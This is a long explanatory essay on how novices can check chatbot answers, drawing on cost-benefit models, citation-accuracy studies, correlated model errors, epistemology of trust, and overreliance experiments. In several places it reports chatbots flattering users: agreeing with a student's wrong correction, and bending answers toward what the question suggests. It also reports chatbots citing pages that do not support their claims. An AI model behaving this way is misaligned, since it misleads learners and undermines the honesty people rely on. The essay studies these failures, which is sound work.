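Students in an exercise like Sakibayev and colleagues' know that there is a mistake to find, but a chatbot's user has to notice the mistake without that knowledge before learning from it. The learner then has to find out what is right, and many can't. In the 2023 class at Georgia Tech, three quarters of the students found nearly all of GPT-4's errors, but 18 of the 28 still couldn't produce a fully correct solution.

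Asking the chatbot to fix its own mistake may not help. According to Shoufan and Esmaeil, the chatbot may repeat the error, or it may apologise and accept whatever the student proposes. A student who correctly suspects an error but proposes the wrong correction could then come away with a new false belief that the chatbot has agreed with.

*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested ways of helping learners with little prior knowledge after they made a mistake. One approach stood out, a language-model tutor that questioned learners and led them through correcting the error. Adding a personalised explanation of the mistake to a generic one brought no detectable benefit. Explaining the right answer didn't reliably work better than showing it, although learners rated the explanations as more effective. The errors were the learners' own rather than a chatbot's, but a beginner who has just discovered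 that a chatbot misled them is in much the same position.

A late correction may not undo all the damage. People tend to keep reasoning from a piece of information after learning that it was false, even when they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the "continued influence effect". Inaccurate feedback can have a similar after-effect. Li, Hsu and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which participants learned nothing from inaccurate feedback and didn't start learning immediately when the feedback became accurate.

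Suppose a chatbot tells the beginner in statistics that a p-value is the probability of the null hypothesis, and a lecturer later corrects this in class. If the correction comes the next day, the beginner may only have to relearn the definition. After a month, the beginner may have used the wrong definition to interpret a dozen studies, and the lecturer's correction won't show which of those conclusions were wrong.

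## What it costs a novice to check an answer

A beginner who looked up the definition of a p-value on the first day would avoid a month of wrong conclusions. But looking things up takes time and doesn't always work, and most of the answers a learner could check are right anyway. A check is worth making when its likely benefit outweighs the time it takes, and that balance can be very different for a novice and an expert.

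### The steps of a check

Suppose the chatbot explains the reading-app trial in six sentences, one of which misdefines the p-value. To check the explanation, the beginner first has to pick out its claims. The incorrect sentence, "There is only a 3% chance that the app makes no difference," looks like another way of writing p = 0.03, so the beginner may not notice that it is a separate claim.

The beginner then has to decide which claims matter. A statistician knows that how to interpret the trial depends on the definition, but a beginner may check the number of pupils instead, because numbers are easy to look up.

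The third step is to find an independent source, one that is unlikely to contain the same mistake. A statistician knows which textbook to open, but a beginner who searches the web may land on a page that repeats the popular misreading.

Even the right page may be hard to understand, because its author probably wrote for readers who already know what a null hypothesis is.

Finally, the beginner has to compare the source with the chatbot's answer, and the two rarely use the same words. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of mistakes in AI-written research reports, instructs people checking one sentence at a time to look for citations elsewhere in the text and to search the sources for both the sentence's key terms and paraphrases of them. A beginner may not know that "if there were no effect" and "under the null hypothesis" can mean the same thing.

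A mistake at any of the five steps can spoil the check, so small weaknesses add up. If the steps are independent, an expert who gets each one right 98% of the time will get all five right about 90% of the time, while a novice who gets each one right about 83% of the time will get all five right only about 40% of the time.

### When a check is worth its cost

On average, a check pays when

chance of error × chance that the check reveals it × loss if the error goes unnoticed > cost of the check.

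Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and each unnoticed error wastes 20 minutes of work. An expert takes half a minute to check an answer and catches 90% of errors, so each check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 20 = 0.9 minutes, which is more than the time it takes. A novice takes five minutes and catches 40% of errors, so each check saves an average of only 0.05 × 0.4 × 20 = 0.4 minutes. Checking is worthwhile for the novice only if an unnoticed error would waste more than 5/(0.05 × 0.4) = 250 minutes.

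| | Cost of a check | Errors revealed | Checking pays above this loss if 5% of answers are wrong | Checking pays above this loss if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.5 minutes | 90% | 11 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Novice | 5 minutes | 40% | 250 minutes | 1,250 minutes |

As models improve, checking becomes less worthwhile for everyone. With a model that gets 1% of answers wrong, checking an answer saves a novice time on average only if an unnoticed error would waste more than 20 hours.

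Switching to a better model can save more time than checking does. Going from a 5% error rate to 1% saves 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 minutes per answer, twice what the novice's check saves, and takes no skill. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) studies this choice with an economic model in which users decide how much effort to put into checking. In its numerical example, a cheap model hallucinates 20% of the time and a more expensive one 13%. The cheap model with more checking is the best choice until more than about a quarter of users have a lot to lose from an error, when the expensive model becomes better. The example assumes that everyone checks equally well. Novices check less well, so the better model should be worth paying for even when a smaller share of them have a lot to lose.

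### Are learners who don't check lazy?

By this calculation, a novice who accepts a routine answer without checking it is using their time sensibly, though real learners may skip checks for other reasons.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 24% said rarely or never. These are self-reports, and people may overstate how often they check. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

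Many of the reasons people gave fit the cost model. Some didn't check because nothing important depended on the answer, while others checked because they would have to send the result to a client. One person wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Other reasons fit less well. One person trusted AI because "it has access to the entire internet", which suggests they misjudged how often it is wrong, and another blamed their laziness.

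In the same survey, 11% said they check answers that look suspicious or contradict what they know. This works better for experts. Suppose, as before, that a novice suspects 15% of wrong answers, an expert suspects 80%, and both suspect 5% of right ones. If 5% of all answers are wrong, an answer the novice suspects has a 14% chance of being wrong, compared with 46% for the expert. A five-minute check of a suspicious answer then saves the novice time on average if a missed error would waste more than about 92 minutes, down from 250 minutes when checking every answer. But the novice never checks the 85% of errors that look fine. Kelley and colleagues similarly warn about people who wait for something suspicious.

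The cost model also leaves out several things that could change whether a check is worthwhile. The most important for learning is that a novice may build on an error. Suppose the wrong definition of the p-value wastes 20 minutes of a beginner's time now, and another 20 minutes for each of a dozen studies that they misread because of it. The total loss is 260 minutes, so the check would have been worthwhile. It takes some knowledge of the subject to see which answers later work will depend on, so a simple rule for novices would be to check definitions and methods, which they will use again, before one-off facts.

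Checking can also teach the learner something, even if the answer was right. But if a missed error would lose the novice 20 minutes, checking is worthwhile only if reading the textbook is worth at least 4.6 of the 5 minutes it takes. That is plausible for a student who needed to read the chapter anyway, but not for one who spends the time searching for the right page.

A poor check can also make a novice reject a right answer. Suppose the check leads the novice to reject 10% of right answers, and each of these mistakes wastes 10 minutes. The average loss is 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95 minutes per answer. This is more than the 0.4 minutes that the check saves, so the check would do more harm than good even if it took no time.

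The model also covers only one learner. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that every reader who wants to verify a scientific text has to repeat the work, and the same is true in a classroom. If 100 students would all rely on the same answer, a lecturer's half-minute check saves them an average of 90 minutes in total.

### Substituting and running

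Some checks take much less knowledge than a textbook search. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) sorts students' descriptions of checking into categories that include solving the problem independently, comparing answers with classmates and asking the AI to recheck its work.

Novices can best check an answer when testing it is easier than finding it. Solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0 requires a method, but testing x = 3 requires only arithmetic: 9 − 15 + 6 = 0. A novice can do this in half a minute and will catch nearly every wrong root, which puts them in the same position as the expert in the cost model.

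But this test can't show that x = 2 is also a solution, or that the equation was the right one for the problem. The Georgia Tech students had a similar difficulty checking the model's setup, because most of its calculations were correct but based on a bad design choice.

Running code tests it only on the inputs the user tries. A program that finds the median may work for three numbers and fail for four, because the median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two. A beginner who tests it only with three numbers will think it works. Choosing the right cases requires understanding the problem. Even experienced programmers who could run ChatGPT's code missed many of its errors in the study by Kabir and colleagues.

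Many of the things learners ask about, such as historical dates, can't be tested by substitution. A beginner could in principle test a chatbot's definition of the p-value by simulating thousands of trials, but someone who could design that simulation would hardly need the definition.

### Opening the cited source

Chatbots that search the web usually attach links to their claims, so the novice doesn't have to find a source. Fabricated references are easy to spot because the link is dead or leads somewhere else. It is harder to tell whether a real page supports the claim.

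In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports answering research questions. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims attached to them. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

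These figures may be too pessimistic. A language model judged whether the citations supported the text, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements. It counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The method also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, including any it was not meant to cover.

Shorter answers may be better supported by their sources. One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the sources, according to *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) found serious sourcing problems in 31% of AI assistants' answers about news, including missing and misleading attributions.

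A claim can be true even if its cited source doesn't support it. *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines citation accuracy as the share of citations whose source supports the attached statement. In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. The sources in the example support the answer's statements in ten places, so the answer is missing six citations that would have been accurate. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found the same problem in real answers. Many claims had support on a different page that the answer cited, or on a page that the model had found but not cited.

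A reader learns more from finding a claim on the attached page than from failing to find it. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong, and the attached page supports 60% of the right claims and 5% of the wrong ones. If the reader finds the claim on the page, the chance that it is wrong falls from 5% to about 0.4%. If the reader doesn't find it, the chance rises only to about 11%. So a novice who finds clear support can usually stop checking, but one who finds none has learned little, and may have missed the support because the page words it differently.

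### Asking the same model again

A novice can ask the model the same question again in seconds, without knowing the subject. One student in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey said that if the answer changes each time, the model is usually guessing. That is reasonable, but an answer that stays the same may still be wrong.

Researchers have reduced errors by having a model answer the same question many times and taking the most common answer. KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math* describes an early test by Pardos and Bhandari (2024), who had ChatGPT solve each problem ten times. Taking the most common answer reduced the error rate from 25% to zero in basic algebra, from 47% to 2% in intermediate algebra and from 27% to 2% in college algebra. In statistics, the rate fell only from 29% to 13%.

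Majority voting works when the right answer is the most likely one. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 70% of the time, the majority of 11 attempts is right about 92% of the time. But if the model is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right only about 8% of the time. Voting therefore removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but makes errors the model tends to repeat more likely to be the final answer. ChatGPT's algebra mistakes apparently mostly varied between attempts, while nearly half of its statistics errors remained after voting.

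Models have improved since 2024, but they still repeat errors. GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option in all 100 attempts at some physics questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science class had collected, with 50 attempts per question. In 77% of cases on a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

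These were graduate-level questions with four options, and GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before answering. A student asking a current model about an introductory course should therefore see far fewer repeated errors. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in only 56% of cases. In a small test of newer models, 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's consistent answers and 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's were wrong. In all these tests, agreement was still weak evidence that an answer was right.

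A novice who asks a model again can learn more by asking about the opposite claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a novice can see this without knowing which. The check misses firm misconceptions, because a model that accepts the false claim and consistently rejects the true one would pass.

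### Asking a second model

Checking an answer with a second model helps if that model makes different mistakes from the first. Several studies have found that models share many of their mistakes, even when they come from different companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average; random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

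Newer models show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a novice has no way of knowing which one to believe. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so choosing among their answers could not have solved these.

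Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

rate of shared errors = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 5% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept a given false claim 0.25% of the time, so the second model would miss 5% of the first model's errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.25 among 15 open models judging true-or-false claims. At that correlation, both models would accept a given false claim 1.4% of the time, so the second would miss 29% of the first model's errors. Choosing a second model from another developer may not help much. When the researchers judged the models by their internal signals instead of their text, pairs from different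 families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family, but both kinds of pairs accepted the same false claims about equally often.

Still, this is a good result for a novice, because the second model exposes 71% of the errors and asking it takes perhaps half a minute. Suppose that both models also misjudge 5% of true claims, with the same correlation. They then disagree on about 7% of claims, and the first model is wrong in half of these. The novice could use the five-minute check only when the models disagree. This takes an average of 0.5 + 0.07 × 5, or about 0.86 minutes per answer, and is worthwhile if an unnoticed error would set the novice back by more than about an hour. Checking every answer is worthwhile only if an error would set them back by more than 250 minutes.

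The advantage shrinks if the leading models share more of their errors than these open models do. At a correlation of 0.6, the second model would miss 62% of the first model's errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Forecasts are a special case, because nobody knows the answer yet and models that have read the same news may make similar predictions. The check also works better if the student asks the second model the original question without pasting in the first answer, since models tend to go along with what a user suggests.

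### When only the source can be judged

Sometimes a novice can't check a claim at all. They can't rerun a medical trial or follow a long proof, and they may not understand any source that would show whether the claim is true. They then have to decide whether to believe it based on where it came from.

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence, if they have good reason to believe that someone else has it. He gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes more rational to defer to an expert than to think for oneself. This applies to the novice, whose poor check rejects so many right answers that accepting every answer would be better.

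Hardwig's argument leaves the novice to judge the expert instead of the claim, because the novice still needs a good reason to believe that the expert has the evidence. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P.D. Magnus argues that most of the strategies people use to judge a source fail with chatbots, though he mostly discusses the ChatGPT of 2023.

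Novices often can't judge an expert's premises, but Goldman thought they could learn something from how a debate goes, for instance when one expert answers every objection and the other avoids them. This doesn't work well with a chatbot, which can quickly produce an orderly defence of either side. Similarly, Magnus argues that an expert style is some evidence of knowledge in a person but not in a language model. He does allow that novices can reject absurd answers. For example, ChatGPT once gave him an answer in which the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and anyone can see from the thesis's name that this is wrong.

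**Agreement.** Goldman pointed out that agreement from other experts adds nothing if they would repeat the first expert's view whether or not it was true. Their agreement is evidence only to the extent that they are more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when the first expert is wrong. In the example of two models with correlated errors, the second agrees about 96% of the time when the first is right and 29% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement therefore reduces the chance of error from 5% to about 1.5%, compared with about 0.3% if the errors were independent. Magnus's claim that consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one is too strong if these correlations are typical, but it is close to true for errors that all models share.

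**Credentials.** A novice can infer from an expert's degree that people who know the subject have examined the expert. Models also pass demanding exams, but their abilities are more uneven than a person's. A model that solves hard mathematical problems may misread a simple diagram, so a good exam result is weaker evidence of its other abilities than it would be for a person. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority at all, because it represents only how people talk and not the world they talk about. One objection is that an instrument, such as a thermometer, can be reliable without understanding anything or caring about truth. Magnus himself believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. Current chatbots can also look things up, which the ChatGPT he describes couldn't do.

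**Interests and biases.** A novice may discount a doctor's praise for a drug if the manufacturer pays the doctor. A chatbot isn't paid, but its developer wants people to keep using it, and its training may have rewarded answers that users like. The resulting bias often depends on who is asking. A novice can look up who pays a human expert, but to detect a chatbot's bias, they would have to notice that their own question suggested the answer. Asking a neutral question is easier than detecting the bias afterwards.

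Goldman thought that novices could sometimes check an expert's track record even when they couldn't follow the expert's reasoning. For example, few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Learners can similarly test a chatbot by asking about things they already know. Magnus objects that success on familiar topics is a poor guide to unfamiliar ones. ChatGPT answered his questions about a well-known argument in the philosophy of science fairly well, then gave terrible answers about a closely related thesis that only a handful of papers mention by that name. He notes that it would be a coincidence if an ordinary source stopped being reliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ended. This is less of a coincidence with a chatbot, because the topics that many people write about tend to be the ones that readers know and that the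 model answers reliably.

A learner's own record of a chatbot's answers would also be too short to show that its error rate is low. If a chatbot gets 30 test questions right in a row, its true error rate could still be almost 10%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the learner would need about 60 right answers in a row, and to be as confident that it is below 1%, about 300.

Published track records for each subject could solve both problems. Experts can write hundreds of questions on a topic the novice doesn't know, grade the answers once and publish the result for everyone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, for example, the 15 models averaged 81% in labour law but only 71% in procedural and administrative law. Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed wanted this kind of information, including one who asked, "What categories are more reliable?"

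Magnus doubts that such statistics can help, because reliability varies with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and developers keep changing their models. These are good reasons to distrust a single figure for all chatbots, but weaker objections to a separate figure for each model and subject, which testers can update with each new version. Wording is the most serious difficulty, because a test made of well-posed expert questions would overstate a model's reliability for novices whose questions contain misconceptions. Testers would need to include questions from real beginners.

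A model's track record in a subject gives the novice the chance of error for the cost model, which they would otherwise have to guess, though even a good record doesn't show which answers are wrong. If a model gets 1% of questions wrong in one subject and 20% in another, the novice's five-minute check is worth doing if an undetected error would lose them more than 1,250 minutes in the first subject, or about 63 minutes in the second.

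## Whether people match their reliance to the model's accuracy

A learner who relied on a model perfectly would accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. Calibrated reliance means coming close to this, and two rates measure how far a person falls short. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers the person accepts, which equals 1 minus the hit rate. The underreliance rate is the share of right answers the person rejects, which is the same as the false-rejection rate.

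A single score can hide the difference between them. This table gives the share of answers that three imaginary readers handle correctly, by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The novice and the expert keep their earlier hit rates of 15% and 80%.

| Reader | Overreliance | Underreliance | Score if the model is right 95% of the time | Score if the model is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
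| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| Novice | 85% | 5% | 91.0% | 71.0% |
| Expert | 20% | 5% | 94.3% | 90.5% |

The person who accepts every answer scores 95% with the better model and beats the expert, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. With the weaker model, the same person scores 20 points below the expert.

### When accepting everything is the best policy

If accepting everything can beat an expert's judgement, it may sometimes be the best thing to do. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs *L* and rejecting a right one costs *M*. With *e* for the model's error rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-rejection rate, accepting everything costs *e* × *L* per answer on average. Being selective costs *e*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *e*)*fM*, which is less only if

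*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e* × *M*/*L*.

If a model is wrong 5% of the time and accepting a falsehood is as bad as rejecting a right answer, the right-hand side is 19. The expert's ratio of hits to false rejections is 80/5 = 16 and the novice's is 3. Both are below 19, so both should accept everything. If accepting a falsehood is twice as bad as rejecting a right answer, the right-hand side falls to 9.5 and the expert should reject answers that look suspicious. The novice should do so only if accepting a falsehood is more than about six times as bad. If the model is wrong 30% of the time and the two mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is 2.3, and even the novice does better by rejecting suspicious answers.

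So accepting everything is often reasonable for a novice with a good model. But whether it is reasonable depends on *e*, and a person who never rejects anything has no way of noticing when *e* rises, for instance when they move from textbook definitions to obscure references.

### What people infer from a model's explanation

People can also feel more or less sure of an answer without accepting or rejecting it outright. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. The paper later appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence (UC Irvine, 2025).

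They used two measures, expected calibration error and AUC (short for "area under the curve"). Expected calibration error is the average gap between a person's confidence and the share of right answers, calculated across groups of answers with similar confidence and weighted by group size. Suppose someone is 90% sure of 50 answers, 35 of them right, and 60% sure of another 50, 30 of them right. The gaps are 20 points and 0, so the calibration error is 10 points. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who always tells them apart.

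A person can do well on calibration error and badly on AUC. For example, someone who feels 95% sure of every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time has a calibration error of 0 but an AUC of 0.5.

In the first experiment, 122 adults in the US each read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in ten academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

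| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal signals therefore held a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, and people got very little of it from the text. An AUC can be converted to the sensitivity measure d′ under the same assumption that suspicion is normally distributed. The gap in suspicion between a random wrong answer and a random right one then averages d′, with a standard deviation of √2, so AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve to the left of *x*. An AUC of 0.59 means a d′ of about 0.3, half that of the imaginary novice. A person with this sensitivity who rejects 5% of right answers catches only about 9% of wrong ones.

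People were also overconfident about the multiple-choice answers, with a calibration error of about 29 points for GPT-3.5. This figure is less worrying than it looks because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right. Anyone who expected a chatbot to be right most of the time, as it may well have been in their experience, would look overconfident on these questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUC, because the models' internal confidence had a much higher AUC on the same questions.

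A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length and wording of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and a third version gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. Across the three models, the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A learner who asks a chatbot for more detail may therefore become more convinced of a wrong answer. People did respond to phrases such as "I am not sure", so changing the wording might help.

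Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations leave out its internal uncertainty, though they tested neither. Human raters prefer long, detailed answers, so training may reward convincing explanations. Alternatively, once the model has written an answer, it may simply continue with text that fits it.

The people who saw multiple-choice questions also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They would have scored higher by copying every answer, even from models that were wrong about half the time. Rejecting an answer raises a test score only if the replacement is more likely to be right, and most participants knew too little to find a better one.

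### Giving up "I don't know"

Outside a test, someone who can't judge an answer can leave the question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied whether people still do this when they have access to an AI. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

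In Study 1a, participants with AI access could ask the live model each question. From Study 1b on, they saw recorded answers from that model. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know". This rule appeared beside every question in Study 3, and the AI's answer appeared automatically in Study 4.

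| Study | People | "I don't know", without → with AI | Right answers, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% → 6% | |
| 1b | 310 | 44% → 3% | |
| 2, no money | 812 in both groups | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2, money | | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3, no money | 843 in both groups | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3, money | | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4, no money | 853 in both groups | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
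| 4, money | | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, average confidence was 30 without the AI and 76 with it, even though the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. The AI's answers must therefore have replaced some that people would have got right by themselves, rather than only filling gaps where they would have said "I don't know".

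Paying participants helped in part. Paid participants asked for advice less often in Studies 2 and 3 (4.9 times instead of 5.4 in Study 2), and those with AI access got more answers right in all three studies. But they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of payment on how often people said "I don't know", but found no sign of this.

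Paid participants gained as much for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. Those with AI access had an average confidence of 74. Given that confidence, they were right to answer almost everything, and their mistake was to believe the AI. By the figures in the table, they would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for paid participants without AI access.

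Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one (which car a character drives in an Italian comedy) but were often right on the others. A person used to models like these could reasonably expect good answers. The experiments show how readily people believe a plausible answer from an AI, but they are weaker evidence that believing it is foolish.

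They also leave out the case that matters most to learners, an AI that is usually right. Since nearly all the advice was wrong, nobody can tell how often participants would have rejected good advice, or whether money made them better at telling good advice from bad or just more doubtful of all advice. People also either remember a film detail or don't, whereas a student can often work out part of an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues see no reason why the effect should be limited to films, but they accept that it may differ with reliable advice.

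### "Cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how people respond to both good and bad advice from AI. It calls adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Across three experiments, 1,372 people attempted seven puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, where a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

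In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when its advice was right and 31% when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. Access also raised their confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and people who got more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

Among people who consulted the chatbot, 79.8% followed wrong advice in the first experiment and 73.2% did so across all three. Reports of the rate differ because the paper contains both figures. Calibrated reliance also requires following right advice, and the paper reports how often people rejected it. Readers can use the two rates to calculate d′, a measure of how well people distinguished right advice from wrong.

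| Experiment | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 2, no time limit | 20% | 25% | 0.2 |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 28% | −0.1 |
| 3, no pay or feedback | 12% | 20% | 0.3 |
| 3, pay and feedback | 8% | 42% | 1.2 |

Under time pressure, people couldn't tell good advice from bad, though some of the rejections may just be cases where they ran out of time to answer. With both pay and immediate feedback, people rejected twice as much wrong advice and also rejected less right advice, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. They still followed most of the wrong advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which showed people that the chatbot was often wrong.

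The rate of about 80% probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of anyway, so some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The drop in accuracy is a fairer measure. Wrong advice lowered the share of solved puzzles by 14 points, and people consulted the chatbot on 53% of the puzzles where its advice was wrong. If the advice affected only those who asked for it, it changed the answer from right to wrong on about 27 of every 100 puzzles where they did.

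The chatbot also didn't clearly leave people worse off. Its advice was wrong about half the time, so their accuracy with it averaged about 51% (the mean of 71% and 31%), slightly higher than without it. Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational, since deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

Marcoccia and colleagues criticise the experiments for recording only whether people were right or wrong, not whether they withheld judgement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* points out that Shaw and Nave didn't test whether a chatbot's human-like manner causes the behaviour. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that they used one kind of puzzle in a single session, so they can't say whether people learn to spot bad advice over weeks of use.

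### Does knowing about AI help?

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help, then estimate how many they had got right. On average, they got 13.0 right but estimated 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65. People who rated their technical knowledge of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores more, though the correlation was small (0.21), and they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

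A correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. People also rated their own AI knowledge in a questionnaire, and those who overrate their knowledge may also overrate their scores. In HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with AI.

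Much of the research has this weakness. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review completed in 2024 found 16 AI literacy scales, 13 of which relied on self-report. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-ratings don't match objective measures. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they managed their use of a model in a science task nor how well they did. A workshop changed what the students did with the model much more clearly than it changed their self-ratings. So the finding that AI literacy is associated with worse self-assessment may be true only of people who *think* they know about AI.

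The evidence on experience with chatbots is also mixed. In the statistics experiment, people with less chatbot experience reported fewer of the chatbot's errors, but the Duke students who used AI most often judged its physics solutions less accurately.

It is also unclear whether using AI makes people worse at judging their own performance. When Fernandes and colleagues repeated their experiment with 452 people and promised a bonus for accurate estimates, AI users overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems, and a group without AI overestimated theirs by 3.9. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and on average they guessed too low whether or not they had used AI earlier. The groups did not differ significantly in the size of this error or in their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

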